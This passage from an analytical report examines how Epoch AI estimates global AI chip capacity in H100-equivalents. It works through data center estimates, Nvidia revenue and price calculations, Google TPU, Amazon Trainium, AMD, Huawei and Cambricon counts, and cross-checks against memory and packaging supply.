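- Papillion rose from 80,000 to 101,000 H100e.
- Lincoln rose from 130,000 to 198,000 H100e.
- Columbus rose from 220,000 to the 332,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Google Columbus*.

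Together with the Omaha buildings, these sites gained 45%, most likely because Epoch AI changed its assumptions about TPUs. Such a change would affect every Google site. Google had about 0.94 million of the 4.9 million H100e running in March. If all its sites needed the same 45% increase, T would rise by about 0.4 million, and the coverage share for March, as recalculated from the June data, would rise from 24% to 26%.

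In China, Epoch AI mostly revised its estimates down. Besides the large cut at Zhangbei and the November cut at Wuhu, it lowered its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e in November and for VNET's site in Ulanqab from 123,000 to 108,000 in early December. The estimates for the four Chinese sites fell by about 165,000 H100e in total, while those for the four Google sites rose by about 224,000. So errors shared by one company's or one country's sites can still partly offset errors elsewhere.

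Other assumptions affect so many sites that if one is wrong, errors elsewhere may do little to offset it. The factor of 1.74 comes from an Nvidia rack, but Epoch AI applies it to servers from Google, Amazon and Huawei too. If the true factor for Google's servers were 1.5, every Google estimate that starts from power would be about 14% too low.

The method can also overstate capacity by treating all of a building's IT power as power for AI. datacenterrichness reports in *Data Centers 2026* that SemiAnalysis estimates Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 gigawatt of capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI. Epoch AI lists 303 megawatts at Google's Columbus site and, in *Google New Albany*, another 333 megawatts nearby, for a total of 636. The estimates may cover different dates and buildings. But if Google uses part of these halls for ordinary cloud computing, T is too high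 there and probably at other Google sites too.

Even a modest correlation between the errors at different sites makes the total much less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between any two sites is 0.25, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For the same 31 sites, the 80% range for the total would widen from about ±10% to ±22%. An error of that size in T alone could put a coverage share of 46% anywhere from about 36% to 56%.

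## Counting the Nvidia chips shipped

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips, which make up most of D, by dividing Nvidia's revenue by chip prices. The result depends on which revenue counts, how it splits among chip models and what each model sold for.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into compute, which covers the chips themselves, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Compute has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure, which grew from $11.3 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

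Nvidia's compute revenue includes some money from renting out computing power and selling AI software. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of compute revenue.

The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip models. The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip until late 2022. The Hopper generation (H100 and H200) followed, then Blackwell (B200 and B300) in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Nvidia doesn't consistently give sales by model, but its executives offer many clues when they present quarterly results. Blackwell, for example, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue one quarter later. For each model, Epoch AI then calculates:

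Number of chips = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share / average price

The price is the hardest input to estimate. Reported prices for an H100 run from $20,000 to $40,000, and it isn't always clear whether a figure is the price of the chip alone or its share of a server's price. Epoch AI uses a price range for each model and year. For the H100 and H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, after the 2023 shortage had eased.

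### A worked example: August to October 2025

Nvidia had about $51 billion of data center revenue in the quarter ending October 26, 2025, of which about $43 billion came from compute. If 97% of the compute revenue came from hardware, that leaves $41.7 billion to divide among the chips.

Hopper chips brought in only about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results call. Sales of the H20, the slower chip for China, were about $50 million, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* also reported. Nearly all the rest of the revenue came from Blackwell chips, and the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue. The table uses prices near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges.

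| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e | H100e per $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,000 | 614,000 | 1,551,000 | 59,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 357,000 | 902,000 | 68,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 39,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $11,400 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | 2.53 million | |

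Epoch AI gets nearly the same result. Its published data assigns about 300,000 Nvidia chips to October 1–26, the last 26 days of this 91-day quarter. At that rate, the whole quarter also comes to 1.05 million chips.

If the true prices were all 20% lower than in the table, the same revenue would correspond to 25% more chips, or 1.32 million. If they were all 20% higher, it would correspond to 17% fewer, or 0.88 million. The total in H100e would change by the same percentages, to 3.2 million or 2.1 million.

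A price uncertainty of this size is realistic for Hopper. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper chips outside China through October 2025. That revenue equals 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

The last column of the table shows why the division of revenue among chip models matters too. If Epoch AI attributed $1 billion to Hopper that Nvidia had earned from the B200, it would undercount computing power by about 29,000 H100e, even if its prices were exactly right. Confusing the B200 with the B300 causes a smaller error, because Epoch AI gives both chips the same peak 8-bit speed. The B300 costs more mainly because it has more memory.

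### Whole servers and single chips

Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. According to one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone.

The right divisor is therefore the compute revenue that Nvidia earns per chip, which lies between the two prices. Epoch AI thinks it is usually much closer to the chip price. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, so Nvidia doesn't earn revenue from many of the other parts. Nvidia-built servers may have made up only about 20% of its data center revenue in 2023, and part of their price counts as networking revenue.

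Blackwell's price per GPU is harder to estimate, because Nvidia's customers mostly install the chips in racks of 72 GPUs that include a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or about $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, counting only compute revenue. Dividing revenue by $46,500, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range, would give about 20% fewer B200s than in the worked example.

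### Dies, fiscal quarters and the L40

A Blackwell GPU contains two dies, separate pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. Nvidia has sometimes counted each die as a GPU. When Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies, so the number of chips was 3 million. Multiplying 6 million by the speed of a whole chip would give about 15 million H100e, as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI chips at the time.

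Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January and runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar, so the quarter from August to October 2026 belongs to fiscal year 2027. To convert Nvidia's results to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that the company sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. When sales are rising, this assumption dates some sales slightly too early, but it doesn't change the cumulative total at the end of the fiscal quarter.

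A chip count based on revenue also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet booked as revenue. Epoch AI adjusts for this inventory in a separate analysis of chip components.

Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a less powerful data center GPU, to zero because it has little information about them. Its model therefore counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At that year's H100 prices, this would inflate the H100 count by roughly 65,000 to 98,000, or at most about 2% of all Hopper chips.

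### The versions made for China

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with US export rules, and they made up around 15% of its sales while it could legally export them. The A800 and H800 have the same H100e values as the A100 and H100, the chips they derive from. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed but sold for more than a third of the H100's price.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s through October 2025. For 2024 alone, its model gives 0.96 million, close to the 1 million that analysts estimated, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. H20s made up 16% of the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's count but only 2% of the computing capacity, so even a large error in the number of H20s would barely change D.

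These chips are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In November 2026, the company assumed no data center compute revenue from China when it forecast its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The count still includes chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia records the revenue when it first sells them.

### Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025, Huang disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped through October, excluding China. This gives outsiders a rare chance to check the revenue method. The last row of the table converts both sets of numbers to H100e, using Epoch AI's speed figure of 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip.

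| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both generations, in chips | 7 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
| Both generations, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but less so in computing capacity, because each missing Blackwell counts two and a half times as much as each extra Hopper. If Nvidia's numbers are right, Epoch AI's D was slightly too low and its coverage share slightly too high.

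Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell difference. The model's 2.54 million Blackwell chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million rather than 6 million.

If the Blackwell price were the only error, Nvidia would have earned about $33,000 per chip rather than the model's average of $39,000. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper. Moving the revenue from the 0.3 million extra Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 0.2 million Blackwells, just enough for the number of dies to round to 6 million. But Epoch AI considers Nvidia's comments on the split between the two fairly specific, which limits how much revenue could be misassigned.

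Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumes. Some of these, such as the B100, are slower, so the shortfall in computing capacity would be smaller than 7%.

The model's Hopper count matches Nvidia's disclosure partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to match it, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the staff raised their price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

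The 15% Blackwell gap is therefore the better guide to how far off the method can be. The upper ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for every quarter add up to 2.97 million Blackwells, just short of the disclosed 3 million. The true number could be as low as 2.75 million and still round to 6 million dies, so the disclosure doesn't prove the intervals wrong. But they are probably too narrow for this generation, even though Epoch AI is more confident about Nvidia's sales than about any other chip company's.

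### The total through October 2025

Epoch AI's January 2026 data gives the following totals for February 2022 through October 26, 2025. These totals include any chips that owners have since retired.

| Chips | Number | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 0.90 million | 0.28 million |
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 million | 4.31 million |
| A800, H800 and H20 | 1.73 million | 0.38 million |
| B200 and B300 | 2.54 million | 6.41 million |
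| Total | 9.5 million | 11.4 million |

Blackwell was barely a year old by then and made up about a quarter of the chips, but it provided more than half of the computing capacity. It therefore matters most for D, and it is also the generation with the largest gap between the model and Nvidia's disclosure.

Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the intervals for every chip and quarter gives a range of 9.6 million to 13.4 million H100e. This assumes that all the estimates are too low or too high together. Independent errors would partly cancel and narrow the range, but a wrong assumption about prices is likely to affect several quarters at once. Replacing the modeled counts of Hopper and Blackwell chips with the disclosed numbers would raise the total to 12.2 million, well inside the range.

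### Bringing the total up to October 2026

Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, reports Epoch AI's figure of 2.96 million H100e for the last three months of 2025. Replacing the partial figure for October with this one brings the Nvidia total to about 13.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is about two thirds of the 20.2 million H100e that Epoch AI used as the world stock in its March 2026 coverage estimate.

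Nvidia's revenue can be used to extend the total roughly to the latest quarter. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If this revenue grew at a steady rate over that year, it came to about $333 billion for the four quarters. At the worked example's ratio of 2.53 million H100e to $51 billion of data center revenue, Nvidia sold another 16.4 million H100e in that year.

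The total would then be about 28 million H100e. If the relative uncertainty is the same as a year earlier, the range is about 23 million to 33 million. The same calculation gives 2.9 million H100e for the last three months of 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. Estimates for later quarters are less certain because the mix of chips, their prices and the share of revenue from networking may have changed.

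The projection includes revenue from Rubin but counts it as revenue from Blackwell and the few older chips in the worked example. Nvidia announced in November that its Rubin racks had shipped, and secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as the cloud companies receiving them. Epoch AI's data through October 2025 has no Rubin chips. In a later analysis of chip sales, Epoch AI said Rubin had recently started shipping, so Rubin chips probably make up little of the stock so far.

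The projection is somewhat too low if Rubin provides more computing capacity per dollar than Blackwell. If Rubin brought in 10% of the latest quarter's revenue and provided twice as many H100e per dollar, the total would rise by about half a million H100e, or 2%. The error could grow quickly in later quarters if Epoch AI or others kept using Blackwell's prices and speed.

For the December 2026 coverage estimate, a three-month lag would exclude chips sold after early September. Nvidia's total by then is about 25 million H100e, or 55% to 67% of the 37 million to 45 million that the growth rates for all companies imply. The other 12 million to 20 million H100e would have to come from companies whose sales are harder to count.

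## Estimating the chips that Nvidia did not make

The chips that Nvidia did not make are harder to count, and they made up about a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025:

| Designer | Capacity at the end of 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 13.6 million H100e | 67% |
| Google | 3.7 million | 18% |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 3.5% |
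| Cambricon | 0.04 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 20.3 million | |

The rows for Google and AMD include extrapolations for the last months of 2025, because Epoch AI's January 2026 data stop on November 2 for Google and September 30 for AMD. These extrapolations assume that both companies' chips kept shipping at the latest rate. The table's total nearly matches the 20.2 million H100e used in the March 2026 coverage estimate.

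### Google's TPUs

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a US chip company that turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate the number of TPUs:

Number of TPUs = AI revenue × custom accelerator share × Google's share / price per TPU

Broadcom's AI revenue includes sales of networking chips as well as custom accelerators. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of the total, or about $13 billion of the $20 billion in fiscal year 2025.

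Google's share of that money is easiest to estimate for 2024, when Broadcom's only other large customer for custom accelerators was Meta. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, is on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, if Google accounted for about 90% of the revenue, as some estimates suggest, its share was roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI gets $12 billion to $13 billion if it assumes that Google's spending on TPUs grew as fast as its total capital spending.

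Neither company publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to produce and adds Broadcom's profit:

Price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

The production cost covers the processor, its memory, the packaging that joins the two, and smaller items such as power hardware and testing. For a TPUv7, these total $4,600 to $5,500. The gross margin is the share of the price that Broadcom keeps after paying for production, and Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 65%. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that it was only 45% to 50%.

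The margin has a large effect on the estimated number of chips. A chip that costs $5,000 to produce would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the same revenue would correspond to 43% more chips at the lower margin.

### A worked quarter

Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* gives Broadcom's AI revenue as $5.2 billion for its third fiscal quarter of 2025, which ended in early August. Broadcom said that 65% of this revenue came from custom accelerators. The table is based on the assumptions that Google accounted for 90% of the accelerator revenue and bought only TPUv6es.

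| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom accelerator revenue | $5.2 billion × 65% | $3.38 billion |
| Google's spending | $3.38 billion × 90% | $3.04 billion |
| Price of a TPUv6e | $1,750 / (1 − 0.57) | about $4,100 |
| Number of chips | $3.04 billion / $4,100 | 742,000 |
| Capacity | 742,000 × 0.93 H100e | 690,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's January data give about 748,000 chips for the same dates. But its price range for the TPUv6e is $3,400 to $5,000, and the same spending would buy 895,000 chips at the low price or 608,000 at the high one.

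An error in the mix of TPU models can affect the estimate more than an error in price. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 229,000 H100e of TPUv6es but only 77,000 H100e of the older TPUv5p. Google says little about how many of each it buys, so Epoch AI relies mostly on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions after expert feedback, mainly because Google seemed to move to new models faster than Epoch AI had thought. The change raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing capacity by 36%. That added about 0.8 million H100e, more than all the Huawei chips in the table at the start of this section.

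After this revision, the January data show that 5.7 million TPUs, with computing power equal to 3.1 million H100e, shipped between late 2022 and November 2, 2025. Adding up the low ends of the 90% intervals for every model and quarter gives 2.2 million H100e, and adding up the high ends gives 4.1 million. As with Nvidia, this range assumes that all the errors are in the same direction.

### TPU shipments in 2026

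In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the second quarter and their combined computing power doubled, so Broadcom must have shipped roughly 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter, equivalent to 1 million H100s.

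The average TPU therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. A TPUv7 equals 2.3 H100e, so the third quarter included some faster chips, unless rounding explains the difference. That fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reported that Broadcom began production shipments of Google's newer TPU 8i in the fiscal quarter that ended on August 2.

Broadcom's revenue offers a rough check. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* put Broadcom's AI revenue for that fiscal quarter at $16.7 billion. If custom accelerators still made up 65% to 70% of that revenue, they brought in about $11 billion to $12 billion. At $12,000 each, the median price for a TPUv7, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. That would leave 12% to 18% of the accelerator revenue for other customers' chips, which is plausible because the bank HSBC had forecast that customers other than Google would make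 up 22% in 2026.

However, the revenue method is getting harder to use. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* notes that Broadcom is also increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, so outsiders have to divide its revenue among more customers. Analysts also disagree about the TPUv7's price. One research firm estimated $8,000, while other reports gave $12,000 to $13,000.

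Broadcom also sells some TPUs in complete racks. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Anthropic's first 400,000 TPUv7s are worth about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing $1 billion of rack revenue by the chip price of $12,000 would give 83,000 chips instead of 40,000.

Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts of 2026 TPU production have risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's, and fourth-quarter shipments grow as fast as Broadcom expects its AI revenue to grow, shipments for the year will total about 2.8 million.

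If shipments rose only slightly between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, TPUs totaled roughly 7 million to 8 million H100e by early September. If the relative uncertainty is the same as in the January data, the true total could be between about 5 million and 10 million.

### Amazon's Trainium

Because there were no Trainium sales to divide by a price, Epoch AI used evidence from data centers. In early January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. In a note in the January data, its staff said they were "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

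The evidence came largely from two sites in the tracker that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI estimates that they had about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025. Those numbers can be scaled up to a total for all sites:

Total = chips at the two sites / (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

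Epoch AI estimates that the sites hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, because Anthropic already used some elsewhere. It puts Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s at 60% to 90%, which it calls a rough guess. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of 1.8 million Trainium2s. Epoch AI's simulation with the same inputs gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

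On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". In March, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the number of Trainium2s from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which reduced the estimated world stock by about 0.74 million H100e.

The total could have been this far off even if the site estimates were right. If the two sites had 1.03 million chips, they held 74% of all Trainium2s, and the original estimate would have been too high mainly because it assumed too many chips at sites that Epoch AI hadn't measured. Epoch AI's two ranges allow for a share anywhere from 42% to 77%.

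Even Amazon's number is somewhat uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count seems to be for early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests these ambiguities could add an error of about 10% in either direction.

Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, differ by a factor of five. A production chart by SemiAnalysis suggests about 200,000 in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips of all types that year. Subtracting some 300,000 Trainium2s would leave about 1 million older ones. Each older chip has only about 0.19 H100e of computing power, so the difference between the estimates is about 150,000 H100e.

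Together, the Trainium2s and the older chips come to about 1.1 million H100e. Amazon's 10% error and the two counts of older chips give a range of 0.9 million to 1.2 million, although this is not a formal 90% interval.

The total leaves out Trainium3, which Amazon made generally available in December 2025. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of the chips that year. Even if each were only as fast as a Trainium2, they would add 0.12 million H100e.

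Trainium3 probably matters much more for 2026. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses it alongside Trainium2 to serve its models. Amazon's custom-chip business has reached an annual pace of $25 billion, according to *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026). That figure is hard to convert into a count of AI chips because Amazon also designs general-purpose processors and earns money from a chip for as long as customers rent it. Amazon plans to offer Trainium to outside customers, which could eventually give estimators actual sales to work with.

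### AMD

AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to many companies, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with its server processor revenue. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate how much of AMD's data center revenue comes from Instinct before dividing by a price.

AMD has disclosed that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips exceeded $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI has less information for 2025. US export controls stopped AMD from selling its MI308 chip in China that spring, and demand for another new chip, the MI325X, was weak. Epoch AI's ranges for Instinct revenue in the first three quarters add up to $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

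That $1.6 billion gap represents a lot of computing capacity because AMD's chips are cheap for their speed. An MI300X provides 1.3 H100e and costs $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000. At $12,500 per chip, $1 billion buys about 106,000 H100e, compared with 68,000 for the B200 in the Nvidia worked example. The range for 2025 revenue therefore corresponds to about 170,000 H100e.

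The January data include about 790,000 AMD chips sold from January 2024 through September 2025, which total 1.0 million H100e. The summed 90% intervals run from 0.7 million to 1.4 million H100e.

The count of AMD's MI300A, a chip designed more for scientific computing than for AI, may be too high. The data include about 114,000 of them. Epoch AI says that the El Capitan supercomputer received most of its 44,500 MI300As in the second and third quarters of 2024 and that sales then slowed, yet the data show the highest quarterly number, 52,000, in the fourth quarter. If El Capitan was the only large buyer, the data may include about 70,000 chips that were never made. Correcting this would change AMD's total by only about 2%, because the same revenue would then have come from other AMD chips, mainly the MI300X.

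The count could grow quickly with AMD's next generation. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Oracle planned to install an initial 50,000 MI450s starting in the third quarter of 2026. Even if each were no faster than the MI355X from 2025, together they would amount to 127,000 H100e, more than all the chips AMD sold in the second quarter of 2025.

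### Huawei

Huawei doesn't publish sales of its Ascend chips, and Epoch AI has no model for estimating their number from revenue. Epoch AI instead compares other analysts' counts and chooses the ones it finds most credible.

Most estimates of the number of Ascend 910B chips for 2024 are close. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the investment firm Bernstein both estimated 450,000. The Financial Times reported only 200,000. Epoch AI uses 400,000, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C. Using the Financial Times figure for the 910B would lower the estimated world stock by just 0.07 million H100e, because a 910B has about a third of an H100's speed.

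The estimates for 2025 differ more, partly because analysts disagree about how many of the chips were 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs. The last column shows the computing power implied by each estimate, using the chip speeds in Epoch AI's data.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 0.55 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 0.53 million |
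| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 0.39 million |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 combined | | 0.07–0.15 million |

Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's figures because they are more detailed and SemiAnalysis specializes in chips. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had relied on processor parts from TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls.

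Chip speed adds further uncertainty. Published figures for the 16-bit speed of Huawei's 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

With all this included, Epoch AI estimates 0.18 million H100e for 2024 and 0.53 million for 2025. Its 90% intervals add up to 0.58 million to 0.86 million for the two years combined. But the 2025 interval, 0.45 million to 0.62 million, excludes Bernstein's estimate. According to notes in the January data, Huawei's unit intervals should not be taken too literally.

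### Cambricon

Cambricon, a much smaller Beijing company, publishes the number of chips it sells. It sold 117,436 in 2025, including some small ones for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates from revenue figures that about 7,200 were these small chips, which leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s, the company's main AI chip.

Cambricon's reported growth implies that it produced about 25,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats them all as Siyuan 590s, and other evidence supports this. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80%, and 79% of Cambricon's revenue came from its largest customer, which many observers believe was ByteDance.

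The chip's speed is less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e. Other reports give a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion, or about 0.35 H100e if the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits. The two years' sales come to 35,000 H100e at the lower speed and 47,000 at the higher one. Epoch AI gives no interval.

Cambricon aims to sell 500,000 chips in 2026. If they were all as fast as a Siyuan 590, they would add about 130,000 H100e, still well under 1% of the world stock.

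### Designers that the totals leave out

Epoch AI believes that the chip designers it doesn't count probably have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent of the world's stock of about 20 million H100e would be roughly 2 million, more than AMD's or Amazon's total. Epoch AI bases this limit on fairly shallow research into individual companies, supply chain data, and the argument that it would hear more about any other company that had reached AMD's scale.

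Some of the missing chips belong to large cloud companies:

- **Meta** said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 500,000 with a tenth of that speed each, they would have 50,000 H100e.
- **Microsoft** has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about them. Epoch AI believes that both Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

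Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications. Meeting that target would have added at most 0.25 million H100e. But Intel missed a smaller target in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so it probably sold far fewer chips.

The startups' share is harder to estimate. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia took over much of the company without fully acquiring it. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI but has released little about its shipments, and Epoch AI knows of no solid public sales figures for SambaNova. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's own first chip in 2026. Other Chinese companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, also design AI chips that the totals leave out.

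The counts also omit early generations of chips. They start in 2024 for Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, and in late 2022 for Google. According to Emberson, designers without earlier data made up less than 10% of chip production in early 2024 and probably less before that. Epoch AI counts about 1.6 million H100e from Nvidia and Google through 2023, so the missing chips from other designers would add at most about 0.17 million H100e.

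### Checking the counts against memory and packaging

Almost every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips placed next to the processor. Most also need advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory and the processor on a shared base. Few companies supply either one, so their output limits how many AI chips anyone can make:

Maximum number of chips = component supply / amount needed per chip

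Epoch AI has estimated the supply of memory and packaging for 2024 and 2025. For memory, it divides a supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share, which gives a world market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it uses industry reports that TSMC's capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) per month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Epoch AI also assumes that a chip uses its memory and packaging about eight weeks before it ships.

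The resulting limit can be loose, as it is for the 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that memory costs $2,880 per chip, or $2.3 billion for 800,000 chips. The world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2025 was already worth about $11.2 billion, enough for 3.9 million TPUv7s if all of it had gone to them.

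Other companies buy most of the memory, and Nvidia's own needs are uncertain. Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips through October 2025 was 460,000 below Nvidia's disclosure. A Blackwell B200 has about as much memory as a TPUv7, so the uncounted chips alone would use enough memory for at least 460,000 TPUv7s.

The memory check would not have caught the mistake about Trainium2 either. The 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI later removed would have needed about $1.6 billion of memory, only 3% of the supply over those two years.

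An estimate based on packaging data was much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon announced a year later. One accurate estimate doesn't prove that the method is reliable, but this one used evidence independent of the size of Amazon's data centers.

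TPU shipments rose by 65% in a single quarter, while industry forecasts for the end of 2026 imply that TSMC's packaging capacity would grow by about 9% per quarter during the year. Google may have received a larger share of the capacity, or TSMC may have expanded faster than expected. Broadcom could also have shipped chips that TSMC had packaged earlier.

Only the supply figures in this check are independent of Epoch AI's chip counts. The memory figures come from suppliers' revenue and analysts' estimates of market share, and the packaging figures come from industry reports. Epoch AI calculates demand by multiplying its own chip counts by the components in each chip. If demand exceeded supply, at least one input would have to be wrong, but the counts could still be too high or too low when demand is below supply.

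The TPU count and the component check also share some inputs, including memory prices. If Epoch AI uses too high a memory price, it will overestimate the price of a TPU and therefore undercount TPUs, but it will also overestimate the cost of the memory in each one. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate of Google's total memory spending can look about right even when the TPU count is wrong.

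### Which counts are least certain

The estimates for 2026 suggest that the world stock is closer to the low end of the earlier projection for early September, which was 37 million to 45 million H100e. Nvidia's chips provided about 25 million by then, and Google's provided 7 million to 8 million. Chips from AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon provided another 3 million at the end of 2025. These four companies would have needed to add only 1 million to 2 million in the first eight months of 2026 to bring the total to 37 million, but 9 million to 10 million to bring it to 45 million, which is about three times what they had shipped in the previous two years.

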